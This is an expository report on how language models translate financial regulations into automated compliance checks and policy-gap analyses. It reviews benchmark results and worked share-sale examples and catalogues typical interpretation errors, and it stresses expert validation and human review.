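# Human Oversight of Language-Model Tools for Financial Compliance

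## Financial compliance, automated checks and the people responsible for them

Financial compliance means making sure that a bank, broker or listed company follows the rules that apply to it. These rules come from legislatures, stock exchanges and supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect financial firms. They cover areas such as money laundering, the capital a bank must hold and the news a listed company must publish. Most large and medium-sized firms have a compliance department. Some of these departments now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read regulations and turn them into automated tests. Human oversight here means that qualified people examine these tools and their results and have the power to overrule them.

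### What a compliance department does

When a shareholder who controls a listed company sells a large block of shares, the price may fall, so an exchange may require the shareholder to tell other investors in advance. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that pairs rules of the Beijing Stock Exchange with computer code, and its examples include fragments of such a requirement. Joined together and simplified, the fragments require a controlling shareholder who plans to sell to announce the plan 15 days in advance, except where a court enforces the sale.

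The department first has to find the current version of the rule and notice that it applies to one of the company's shareholders. Then it has to decide what the rule requires, including who counts as a controlling shareholder and whether the 15 days are calendar days or trading days. The answer may be in a different provision, and a place where one provision depends on the text of another is called a cross-reference. This step produces a set of obligations, each a single thing that a rule requires or forbids a named party to do under stated conditions. There are usually more obligations than you would expect from the length of the text. Li and colleagues split 29 clauses on the dealings of large shareholders into 107 compliance units, which are obligations broken into subject, condition, constraint and context so that a programmer can code them.

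Once the department has identified the obligations, it builds controls. A control might be a form that the shareholder fills in before selling, or a compliance check, which is a test, usually run by software, of whether an action, document or policy meets a rule. For the share sale, the check compares the date of the announcement with the date of the first trade. Later someone tests the control, for example by reviewing last year's sales to see whether it detected the late announcements. Finally the department reports its findings to management and the board and, where the rules require it, to the exchange or the supervisor.

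Li and colleagues note that their system covers only part of real compliance work, which also includes assessing risks and evaluating internal controls.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest tools are rules that people code by hand. For example, a compliance officer decides that "15 days" means calendar days, and a programmer writes code that raises an alert whenever the gap between announcement and sale is shorter than that. Someone has to revise the code each time the regulation is amended. Li and colleagues describe such systems as precise and explainable, but hard to scale and slow to adapt when regulations change.

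Statistical models instead learn patterns from past data and give each new case a score. The European Banking Authority, the EU's rule-writing body for banks, gives a typical example: models that detect anomalies in the amounts, frequencies and counterparties of transactions, which may point to fraud or operational error (EBA, 2025). Such a model does not use the text of a law. Its score indicates that something is unusual, but an unusual transaction can be lawful, and the model may miss a breach that looks ordinary, such as a sale announced three days late.

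A language model can start from the regulation itself. It can answer a compliance question directly or, as in the system that Li and colleagues built, break the text into parts and write code that runs on company data. Either way, deciding what the rule requires has moved from a person to the software. To write a working date comparison, the model has to choose between calendar days and trading days, and the finished code looks equally tidy whether or not anyone raised the question. With a hand-coded rule, a person made that choice and can explain it. A firm can ask a lawyer to examine the model's choice afterwards, but the lawyer then starts from a finished answer instead of the text, which is a different and possibly harder job.

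Interpretation errors are therefore a more prominent concern with the third kind of tool. An interpretation error is a check that runs as written but applies a reading of the rule that the law does not support. Programmers working by hand can make the same mistake, but this kind of tool may put a reading into code before any qualified person has considered it.

### How widely firms use language models for compliance

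Several surveys from 2026 measure AI use in finance, but their published figures do not separate out language models that read regulation. The closest figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), whose partners included public bodies such as the Bank for International Settlements. About 14% of the financial firms surveyed had fully deployed AI for regulatory compliance and another 27% were piloting or developing it, together 138 firms. Including pilots, 57% used AI for fraud detection and 52% for checks on money laundering and customer identity. Among firms with mature AI programmes, 63% used AI for regulatory compliance in some form, compared with 34% of other firms.

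Those compliance figures cover AI of every kind, including statistical models, so the 41% total is a ceiling for language models in that sample. It is only a rough one, because some firms may have filed such tools under legal work, which the survey counted separately. The sample also leans towards young technology companies, with 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Most of these firms have access to language models, since 71% had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

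UK surveys also suggest that financial firms are using more AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth joint survey in October, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 responding firms used AI, and that generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used AI, and that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of use cases. Use very likely increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the categories do not match exactly and the respondents changed.

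Perhaps little of this growth is in compliance. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the systems in the 2026 survey, and no other area for more than 11%. Legal departments seem to have adopted language models early, though. Foundation models made up 29% of their AI applications in the 2024 survey, according to Tech Monitor.

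Evidence from other supervisors is thinner. A consultancy's digest, iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), summarises a speech by Pedro Machado of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, who said that over 85% of the large banks it supervises use AI and that its use has spread into legal analysis. But the EBA's undated *Special topic* on AI lists supervisory reporting and conduct-risk monitoring among the uses that fewer EU banks have adopted. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found that generative AI was concentrated in productivity and customer experience, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Financial firms now appear to use language models widely, but for compliance work, more of them appear to be experimenting than to have finished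 deploying the models.

### Missed violations and false alerts

A compliance check can miss a violation or raise a false alert. A missed violation is a real breach or policy gap that the check reports as compliant or does not report. A false alert is a compliant case that the check reports as a breach or gap. In an invented example, a check runs on 1,000 share sales, 50 of which broke the announcement rule.

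| | Check reports a breach | Check reports no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 40 | 10 (missed violations) | 50 |
| Compliant sale | 20 (false alerts) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real problems that the check finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when breaches are rare. This check gives the right result for 970 of the 1,000 sales, but a check that never raised an alert would give the right result for 950.

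An error in interpreting a rule can cause false alerts or missed violations. If the code omits the exception for court-enforced sales, it wrongly flags every such sale made without advance notice. If it counts the 15 days from the board's approval of the plan instead of from the public announcement, it treats late announcements as compliant.

The firm will learn of these two mistakes in different ways. When the tool raises a false alert, an officer opens the case, finds the court order and closes the alert. After the tenth one, the officer complains to whoever maintains the tool. False alerts also take up staff time, and supervisors hear about them. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the EBA, named false positives in fraud detection as part of the worry about automation. A missed violation creates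 no case for an officer to open, so it stays among the 940 sales that the check passed until an auditor, an inspector or an angry investor has a reason to look at it.

A firm can estimate precision from its ordinary work, since staff look into the alerts anyway. Estimating recall takes extra work, because someone has to compare the passed cases with reference answers, the expert-approved results used to score a tool's output. Even then, the check can easily miss breaches when they are rare. If a tool misses ten violations among 940 passed sales, a reviewer who draws 100 of those sales at random can expect to find about one violation and has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a breach on sight. A reviewer who has adopted the tool's interpretation of the rule will agree that a late announcement was on time.

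### Who does what

The firm has the duty to obey the rules, and several groups share the work. Business staff carry out the regulated act, as when a trader places an order or a company secretary files an announcement. Compliance officers interpret the rules, design the checks and deal with the alerts. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, test whether the controls work. Outside counsel, lawyers from an independent firm, give an opinion when a rule is unclear or the stakes are high. The supervisor enforces the rules and can inspect the firm, under duties that differ by country. Li and colleagues describe traditional compliance checking as costly, slow work for legal, risk and audit teams, and that cost is much of the reason for automating it.

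Risk and compliance staff are often called the "second line" because they check the business staff, who are the first line. In late 2025 the Bank of England held roundtables with firms on what constrains their use of AI. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists cautious second-line functions and traditional model validation methods among the things that slow deployment. Firms presented this as a problem, but it is also evidence that the second line does hold tools back at some firms.

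This division of labour is more complicated when an outside vendor builds or supplies the tool. Tech Monitor reported that third parties supplied 64% of the AI use cases in risk and compliance in the UK's 2024 survey. When such a tool is used to interpret regulations, the vendor's model produces the first interpretation, and the firm's officers may know little about how. In the 2026 survey, according to Wraight, only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight also reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and on contracts, and 54% had difficulty applying model risk management to vendors' models. These figures cover AI systems in general, and a compliance team may well study a regulatory tool more closely than a chatbot for staff. Still, a vendor's assurance that a tool is secure and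 well tested does not establish that the tool has interpreted a disclosure rule correctly.

The parties also disagree about who should answer for a mistake. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case. The UK position on outside suppliers is less open than those answers suggest, because regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and risk management when they buy from a third party, as Wraight notes.

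### Validation before use and review during use

People can oversee a compliance tool at two stages. In expert validation, qualified people examine the tool or its checks before the firm relies on them. For the share-sale rule, a securities lawyer would compare the code with the regulation and test difficult cases, such as a sale on the fourteenth day, a sale under a court order, or a sale by someone who holds shares through another company. In human review, staff examine individual outputs while the tool is in use. For example, an officer might check the documents behind an alert about a sale on the twelfth day and decide whether there was a breach.

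Validation and human review catch different problems. Validation can stop a misreading before it affects any cases, but it covers only the version that the experts examined and the situations they thought to try. Human review deals with real cases, including unusual ones. However, if staff see only the alerts, their review can clear false alerts but won't find any missed violations.

Merkeviciute, an EBA official, told Insurance Journal that humans should oversee a chain of AI processes at numerous points, not only at its end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that the technology already exists to fully automate tasks such as know-your-customer checks, but that banks should still keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". He did not say how large that minimum should be.

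Practice in the UK is uneven. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full 2026 survey had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, and most deployments supported human decisions. Although 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

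In the ethics statement of their paper, Li and colleagues warn of over-reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when the user should have checked or rejected it, and of incorrect interpretations that lead to erroneous compliance decisions. They want domain experts to validate the generated code and checks before anyone relies on them for actual decisions, and they recommend responsible human oversight when the tool is in use. This advice is sensible but very brief. It does not specify which experts, how many checks they should read, or what share of the misreadings they would find. The two dangers are connected, since a wrong interpretation causes harm only when the people who should have caught it accept it. The open questions are how often they catch it and what a firm can safely conclude from their review.

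## How a language model turns a regulation into a check

Developers have built at least two kinds of tool that start from the text of a rule. One kind turns the rule into code that tests what people did, such as when a shareholder sold shares. FinCheck, which Li and colleagues built to demonstrate their Compliance-to-Code dataset, works this way. The other kind compares the rule with the firm's own written policies and reports what is missing from them. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one such system.

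### From legal text to code

FinCheck works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the regulation into compliance units and marks how they relate to each other.
2. A second model writes Python code from the units.
3. A data query fetches the company's records from Wind, a Chinese financial data provider, and the code runs on them.
4. A language model turns the result into a report for the user.

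The system uses no language model in step 3, when it compares the facts with the rule. The same records therefore always produce the same result, and an auditor can read the code to see why. In tests by Li and colleagues, over 92% of the generated programs had comments linking the code to the units it was based on.

A model that judges each case directly is less stable. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested leading models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft certification and got the other seven wrong in all ten repeats. By April, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. A firm that had validated the model in March would therefore have been using a model that behaved differently a month later. Simpson and colleagues work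 for a company that develops software for running rules as code, so they have an interest in this argument.

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in finance. They used four current model configurations as traders and as monitors in a simulated market. The traders submitted orders that broke coded trading rules. The monitors' scores for detecting market manipulation fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when the researchers removed names that revealed each actor's role.

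Code avoids this kind of drift, but it repeats any mistake it contains until someone changes the code, so getting the first two steps right matters a lot.

The first step records each unit's subject (who must comply), condition (when), constraint (what they must or must not do) and any context needed to apply it, such as a definition. An exception becomes a negative condition, so "except for judicial enforcement" becomes "the sale is not a judicial enforcement". The dataset also records four relations between units. The examples in this table are invented.

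| Relation | Effect | Share of relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| refer to | The unit needs information from another provision | 61.1% | The share-sale rule relies on a definition of "controlling shareholder" in another article |
| only include | If the unit's condition holds, only the target unit applies | 19.7% | Someone selling shares bought on the open market need only report the sale afterwards |
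| should include | Whoever falls under this unit must also satisfy the target unit | 17.1% | A spouse who receives the shares in a divorce must also follow the announcement rule |
| exclude | If the unit's condition holds, the target unit does not apply | 2.1% | A separate article suspends the announcement rule during a takeover |

The "refer to" relation matters mostly while the model is writing code, because it shows where to find the missing information. The other three matter mainly after the code has run, when the system combines the results for the units. If the system misses an "exclude" relation, the final answer can be wrong even if the code for each unit is correct.

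The dataset covers 361 individual articles, which Li and colleagues call regulations, totalling about 53,000 words. They come from Beijing Stock Exchange documents in force on 1 January 2025 and cover ten topics, including share buybacks and inside information. Specialists in securities law, compliance and audit started from a language model's suggestions and divided the articles into 1,159 units with 864 relations. They derived 68 patterns of logic from the units that suit calculation, then varied the numbers and constraints in these patterns to produce 307 coding tasks. The tasks are therefore less varied than their number suggests. They are probably also easier than the full rulebook, because the team left out highly exceptional provisions and any so ambiguous that no expert opinion was available.

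### The share-sale rule as a check

The share-sale rule from the previous section shows what the steps produce. Unit 2 adds a limit of three months, another fragment that Li and colleagues quote. The code, the cases and the way the units fit together are invented.

| Field | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder |
| Condition | Plans to sell shares, and the sale is not a judicial enforcement | Has announced a plan to sell |
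| Constraint | Shall announce the plan 15 days in advance | The selling period must not exceed 3 months |
| Context | Definition of "controlling shareholder" in another article | Same definition |
| Relation | Should include unit 2 | None |

A model might write this code for unit 1:

```python
def check_notice(sale):
    if not sale["controlling_shareholder"]:
        return "not applicable"
    if sale["judicial_enforcement"]:
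        return "not applicable"
    if sale["announced"] is None:
        return "breach: no announcement"
    notice = (sale["first_sale"] - sale["announced"]).days
    if notice < 15:
        return f"breach: {notice} days' notice"
    return "compliant"
```

A similar function for unit 2 would compare the start and end dates in the plan. Because of the "should include" relation, an ordinary sale passes only if it satisfies both units. Here is what the code for unit 1 returns for two sales:

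| | Ordinary sale | Court-enforced sale |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 March 2026 | None |
| First sale | 16 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| Judicial enforcement | No | Yes |
| Output | breach: 14 days' notice | not applicable |

For the ordinary sale, the report might explain that the shareholder sold 14 days after the announcement and that the rule requires 15.

Both results are right if "15 days" means calendar days, which is how the code counts. If the shareholder had waited until 17 March, the code would have returned "compliant", even though only 11 trading days would have passed.

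The code also depends on facts it is given. It reads "controlling shareholder" as a yes or no, so a person or another program must already have applied the definition. The company's records may not show whether a court ordered a sale. If the system treats a blank as "no", it will raise a false alert for every such court-enforced sale without an announcement.

A newer design makes some of these choices easier to find. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) divides the code for each provision into three parts: when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions. In the share-sale code, the first two tests would go under "when it applies", and a lawyer could review them separately from the date calculation. An automated verifier then scores the code on points such as logical completeness, and the model revises it for up to ten rounds by default.

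Their main example also depends on timing. A Korean agency passed facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but published the details only in October 2021. When a language model judged the case directly, it noticed the publication and called the agency compliant. The new system expanded its checklist to cover whether the agency had disclosed the arrangement in June 2020, and it found the violation. The system scored 3.1 to 12.3 points above competing methods on European AI law and on European and Korean privacy law, but only 1.3 and 1.4 points above on US telemarketing and tax rules. The verifier can compare the code with the text of the provision but has no independent source for what the provision means, so I expect a plausible misreading to survive all ten rounds.

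### How often the code was right

Li and colleagues counted a program as correct if it ran and passed every test written for the task. Their best model for writing code was Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model from 2025 with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows how often its first attempt was correct. All prompts included one worked example, and each figure is the better result from two prompt styles.

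| What the model received | All 307 tasks | One or two missing lines (215 tasks) | Three missing lines (34 tasks) | Whole program (58 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regulation | 53% | 68% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Expert-made units and relations | 61% | 70% | 47% | 35% |
| Units, relations and reasoning steps | 78% | 85% | 64% | 62% |

The overall scores overstate the tool's ability, because in 70% of the tasks the model only had to fill in one or two missing lines of an otherwise complete program. Whoever wrote the rest of the program had already made most of the decisions about what the rule means. The whole-program tasks are much closer to what a compliance department would want, and the model almost never solved them when working from raw text.

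Expert-made units hardly changed the score on the tasks with a few missing lines. Nearly all of the rise from 53% to 61% came from the whole-program tasks. Without a worked example, the model solved none of these tasks, even when it had the units.

The reasoning steps helped still more, but they gave the model much of the answer. They explain, in eight steps on average, how to get from the regulation to the code, and experts had reviewed them. The 78% therefore measures how well the model can carry out a plan once somebody else has interpreted the rule. A firm that buys a tool to save its lawyers the work of interpreting rules shouldn't expect the same result.

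Models were also poor at producing the units themselves. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest at finding where each unit begins and ends, with 49%, while Qwen3-8B scored 29%. When models worked from model-predicted units, Li and colleagues traced about 45% of the failures to mistakes in this first step. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised Qwen3-8B's boundary score only to 31% and lowered its coding score from 60% to 55%.

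A model is more likely to produce a correct answer if it gets several attempts. With units and reasoning steps, at least one of five attempts was correct on about 85% of the whole-program tasks. But a firm needs good tests to pick out the correct attempt, and someone has to work out the right answers before writing those tests.

### Results from 2026 models

The best 2026 models are much better at this kind of work, though the evidence is indirect because the 2026 studies used other benchmarks and mostly covered other areas of law.

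In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on tax returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark. The table gives the share of returns the programs got right, first when the model wrote the program in a single pass and then when it could revise the program after seeing how it ran.

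| Model | Single pass | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% |

Writing a program worked better than calculating the return directly. Without a program, GPT-6 got only 38% of returns right, or 66% with web search. Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model that firms could run on their own computers, got none right (bottom row). It is newer than the model that Li and colleagues tested and the same size.

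One wrong line can make the result of a long calculation wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in 89% of the individual boxes correctly in a single pass, but got only about half of the returns entirely right. Similarly, getting one condition wrong in a disclosure rule with ten conditions can make the whole check wrong.

Tax forms are also a relatively easy test. Han and colleagues point out that the instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers, gather each year's changes in one place and need far less legal interpretation than statutes. The researchers could also use worked returns from open-source tax software to find and repair mistakes, whereas a new exchange rule has no worked answers until an expert writes them.

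Company regulation looks more like the task in Bae (2026), *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. The task is to determine whether a Korean listed company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. This requires at least five provisions from a statute, a decree, its annexes and the transitional clauses attached to amendments. Bae coded a reading of these rules by hand, then had language models write their own versions.

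When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its code agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' disclosures about themselves in only 89.0%. Bae's own code matched the disclosures at nearly the same rate, 89.1%. The model had reproduced one person's reading almost perfectly, including the places where that reading departs from practice. The disclosures are not proof of the law either, because companies judge their own status and can get it wrong. Bae's code also leaves out the tests of who owns the company. Still, a score against one person's reference answers mostly measures agreement with that person. The same caution applies to the tests in Compliance-to-Code, although several experts wrote and reviewed those.

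Even 98.9% is less impressive given that the model reached 93.9% with no legal text. Many of the companies are presumably so far from the size limits that almost any version of the rule gives the right answer. Companies protected by a transitional clause were harder. For them, the average agreement with Bae's code was 92.2%, and individual programs ranged from 73.5% to 100%, although the model received the same provisions each time it wrote a program for a given year.

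Leaving out a provision can do far more damage. For companies that the transitional clause covered in 2015, code written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched 93.5% of disclosures when the supplied text included the clause, but only 34.8% when the model received a standard list of articles without it. A strong model can't make up for a missing provision unless it already knows the law or happens to reach the same result another way.

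An earlier result from 2026 is less encouraging. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, asked GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, to turn Dutch environmental rules into decision models. In 51% to 53% of test scenarios, on average, these gave the same answer as the expert-made models that the Dutch government runs on its permit website. The test was harsh because it gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones, and a model that reasons first would probably do better.

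Graus also compared two kinds of help. Labels showing who does what to whom, similar to the fields of a compliance unit, made the structure of the generated models only slightly closer to that of the official ones, or no closer, depending on the type of model. A list of the exact inputs and outputs helped much more. For the share-sale rule, this would mean specifying in advance that the records contain an announcement date, a first sale date and a field for judicial enforcement. A compliance department could prepare such a list with fairly little effort, although choosing the fields already involves some interpretation.

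### Comparing rules with a firm's own policies

Many obligations are hard to turn into a calculation. A rule may require a bank to assess whether an investment suits a client, and nobody can tell from a database field whether the bank did so properly. A firm can at least check whether its internal policies require staff to do what the rule requires. Guo and colleagues built a system that does this for rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the EU's MiFID II directive on investment services and the Basel III standards for banks.

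When a new rule arrives, the system first extracts the obligations. A relatively small language model trained on legal text marks the regulated party, the deadlines, the thresholds and other details. It also classifies each sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation, and links each cross-reference to the provision it cites.

Next comes retrieval, the search for related legal text. The system scores each passage by similarity of meaning and by shared keywords:

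score = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.3 × keyword match

It keeps the five best passages and re-ranks them using a knowledge graph, a map of 12,847 provisions and the links between them. A passage moves up if it is one or two links from the new rule. The graph is incomplete. Experts listed every cross-reference in a sample of 150 provisions and estimated that the graph contained 87% of them.

The system then compares each obligation with every clause in the firm's policies. Each pair's alignment score is the similarity of the two texts multiplied by a factor that accounts for different names for the same thing, such as "bank" and "credit institution". If every clause scores below a threshold for an obligation, a language model classifies the policy as compliant or as having a partial or full gap. It also drafts an explanation and a recommended change, and a separate program checks the explanation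 against the legal sources.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, a MiFID II rule required investment firms to obtain information about a client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives when giving advice. The bank's policy covered finances and objectives when a client first signed up, but did not require staff to reassess knowledge and experience each time they gave advice. The alignment score was 0.52, below the threshold of 0.6, and the system reported a partial gap, which an analyst confirmed.

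The threshold is supposed to let the firm balance false alerts against missed gaps. The researchers used 0.6 for their main evaluation and 0.45 for the trial at the bank, where they wanted to miss fewer gaps. They report that with the lower setting, recall for full gaps rose from 79.8% to 91.2% and precision fell from 83.2% to 72.8%. They also estimate that false alerts rose from 1.3 to 3.7 a day, while missed obligations fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per 100 pages.

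These results do not fit the mechanism as the paper describes it. If the system flags whatever scores below the threshold, lowering the threshold should produce fewer alerts. The MiFID II gap scored 0.52, so the system would not have flagged it at a threshold of 0.45. Perhaps the deployed system applies the threshold to a different score, or the paper states the direction backwards. The trade-off is plausible, but a firm that adopted the published rule and lowered the threshold to catch more gaps could miss more of them.

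A score based on similarity can also miss small differences that matter. Suppose the firm's policy requires controlling shareholders to announce a sale 10 days in advance, while the rule requires 15. The two sentences are almost identical, so the alignment score could easily be high enough for the pair to skip the closer examination. I'd want to see a system like this tested on policies that differ from the rule only in a number or an exception.

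Guo and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented share-sale check in the previous section has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, which gives it an F1 of about 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is high only when both are high. It weights them equally, although a compliance department may care much more about missed violations than about false alarms.

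The system's F1 for detecting gaps was 87.7 when it was given obligations that experts had extracted correctly. The score fell to 83.4 when the system had to extract the obligations itself from 150 documents it had not seen. Most of the loss, 2.9 of the 4.3 points, came from marking the wrong stretch of text as a party, deadline or other detail. Unresolved cross-references accounted for another 1.0 point, and confusion between categories such as obligations and recommendations accounted for 0.4. The lower score is the relevant one for a buyer, because in real use the system has to extract the obligations itself.

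This drop is much smaller than the difference expert-made units made to whole-program scores in Compliance-to-Code. One likely reason is that a policy comparison can still be correct when the extraction is slightly wrong, whereas code with a wrong condition usually fails a test. But the two scores measure different things, so the smaller drop doesn't show that policy comparison is the safer design.

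The average also doesn't show how often the system misses full gaps, which matter most. At the 0.6 threshold it missed 17 of the 85 in the test data. All 423 pairs of obligations and policies came from one institution. At a second bank, the F1 was 84.1 before the system was adjusted to that bank's policies. The models are also old. The language model that classifies the gaps is a version of Meta's LLaMA 3, and the main outside comparison, GPT-4o with similar retrieval, scored 84.2. A current model might do better, especially at classification.

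Other evidence also suggests that matching rules to company documents is hard. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, paired paragraphs of international accounting standards with passages from company accounts. They asked three leading models from 2025 whether each passage met the requirement, failed to meet it or had nothing to do with it. All three gave the same answer for only 55.8% of 20,000 pairs. On the pairs where they disagreed, which were presumably harder, the best single model had an F1 of about 71 against human labels. A classifier trained to combine the three models' answers with the text reached 81.7.

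Finding the right paragraph was even harder. For standards that the search system had not seen in training, its top 15 results contained only 45% of the relevant paragraphs. A policy comparison based on those results would leave out the other 55%.

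## How a rule with a clear meaning is mistranslated

A compliance check can misapply a rule whose meaning no one disputes. If a rule exempts court-enforced sales and the code flags them anyway, any securities lawyer will call the code wrong. Provisions that competent lawyers read differently raise other problems, so the share-sale example assumes that the exchange's own definitions make "days" mean trading days and bind the company's actual controller as well as its controlling shareholder. An actual controller is whoever ultimately directs a company, sometimes through other companies and without directly owning many shares.

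### Five mistakes in the share-sale check

Mistakes can occur when the model splits up the text, when it writes the code, or when the code looks for the facts. Each mistake in this table is a small change to a check that otherwise works.

| Where it arises | Mistake | Change to the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | Dropped exception | The exemption for court-enforced sales is in a separate sentence and never reaches the compliance unit | A false alert for every court-enforced sale without notice |
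| Identifying the party | Wrong party | The code tests only for a controlling shareholder | The actual controller's sales return "not applicable" |
| Calculating the period | Calendar days for trading days | The code subtracts one date from the other | A sale after only 11 trading days passes |
| Writing the logic | Flag applied to the wrong period | One court-enforced sale switches the check off for all later sales | Later sales without notice pass |
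| Finding the facts | Missing field replaced by a guess | The records have no field for court orders, so the code searches each sale's description for the word "court" | An ordinary sale to "Court Street Capital" passes, and a "judicial auction" raises a false alert |

It is easy to miss that the code checks the wrong party, because the controlling shareholder and the actual controller are often the same person. Suppose instead that Ms Lin owns a holding company that owns 60% of the listed company. The holding company is the controlling shareholder and Ms Lin is the actual controller. She also owns 2% of the listed company in her own name. If she sells that 2% without notice, the code classifies her as not the controlling shareholder and runs no further checks.

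The misplaced flag takes only one missing line:

```python
exempt = False
for sale in sales:                    # in date order
    if sale["judicial_enforcement"]:
        exempt = True
    if exempt:
        continue                      # skip the check
    print(check_notice(sale))
```

The code should set `exempt` back to `False` before it processes each sale. Currently, it exempts every sale that follows a court-enforced sale in March.

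Only the dropped exception produces nothing but false alerts. The other four mistakes can all hide real breaches.

### Where the failures in Compliance-to-Code arose

Li and colleagues sorted the failures of a fine-tuned model that wrote code from model-predicted units, the setting closest to real use.

| Source of the failure | Share | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring the text | about 45% | Conditions confused with constraints, lost context, units that begin or end in the wrong place |
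| Complex logic | about 30% | Interacting thresholds and deadlines, deeply nested exceptions |
| Numbers and entities | about 15% | Small slips in formulas, dates off by one day, a controlling shareholder taken for an actual controller |
| Ordinary code faults | about 10% | Syntax errors, misused software libraries, output in the wrong format |

Some tasks in the first row would probably also have failed at the logic, the failure type in the second row. If a unit has already lost its exception, it is unknown whether the model could have coded that exception correctly. Better structuring would therefore remove fewer than 45% of the failures. The logic failures occurred mostly in tasks where the model had to write the whole program.

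The faults in the last row matter least to a lawyer. Li and colleagues note that these faults do not necessarily reflect a misunderstanding of the regulation, and ordinary software tests would find most of them.

Li and colleagues also describe mistakes that two larger models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, made when given a rule about bonus shares. Bonus shares are new shares that a company gives its existing shareholders for free. The examples show what kinds of mistakes the models made, but not how common they were.

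Gemini 2.5 Pro's code detected distributions by checking for changes in the company's total share capital. That number also changes when a company sells new shares, so the code could treat an ordinary fundraising as a distribution. The code also omitted an adjustment to earnings per share that the larger number of shares required. Once it had detected a distribution, it applied the flag to all future periods, the same mistake as in the loop above.

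Qwen3-235B's data had a "bonus share ratio" column that contained the answer, but the model wrote checks based on hypothetical or missing fields. Where the data had no explicit record of a disclosure, its code used an oversimplified test of compliance. A person who knew the database would have spotted the first mistake at once. The second is harder to see because the code still returns an answer for every company.

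### Cross-references and unstated obligations

Splitting the text correctly is harder when part of the rule is elsewhere. Guo and colleagues measured this in their policy-comparison system using "grounding accuracy", roughly the share of the system's output that the legal sources support. A separate program scored the output.

| Cross-references in the obligation | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
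| One | 93.4% |
| Two | 89.8% |
| Three or more | 84.6% |
| Nested conditions across several articles | about 79% |

Accuracy falls by three and a half to five points at each step from no references to three or more, about what you would expect if each reference had its own small chance of causing an error. Output length may also explain part of this decline, because an obligation with many references probably needs a longer explanation. Accuracy was 96.1% for very short outputs and 89.4% for the longest ones. The figure for nested conditions comes from only 38 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 89%.

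The scoring program also makes mistakes. Its results differed from human experts' judgments on 16 of 200 outputs. About ten of these differences came from confusing neighbouring provisions, such as Articles 25(1) and 25(2) of the same directive. Four concerned the difference between "should" and "shall", which can determine whether a sentence creates an obligation.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows how a reference gets lost. An amendment to the Basel III standards changed which assets a bank may count towards its liquidity buffer. To apply it, the system needed an earlier Basel document and an article of the EU's capital rules. A search by similarity of meaning ranked the earlier document seventh, too low for the system to keep it, and did not return the EU article at all. The system recovered both by following links in its map of provisions, but the map lacks some links, and where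 one is missing, the model receives text that looks complete but isn't.

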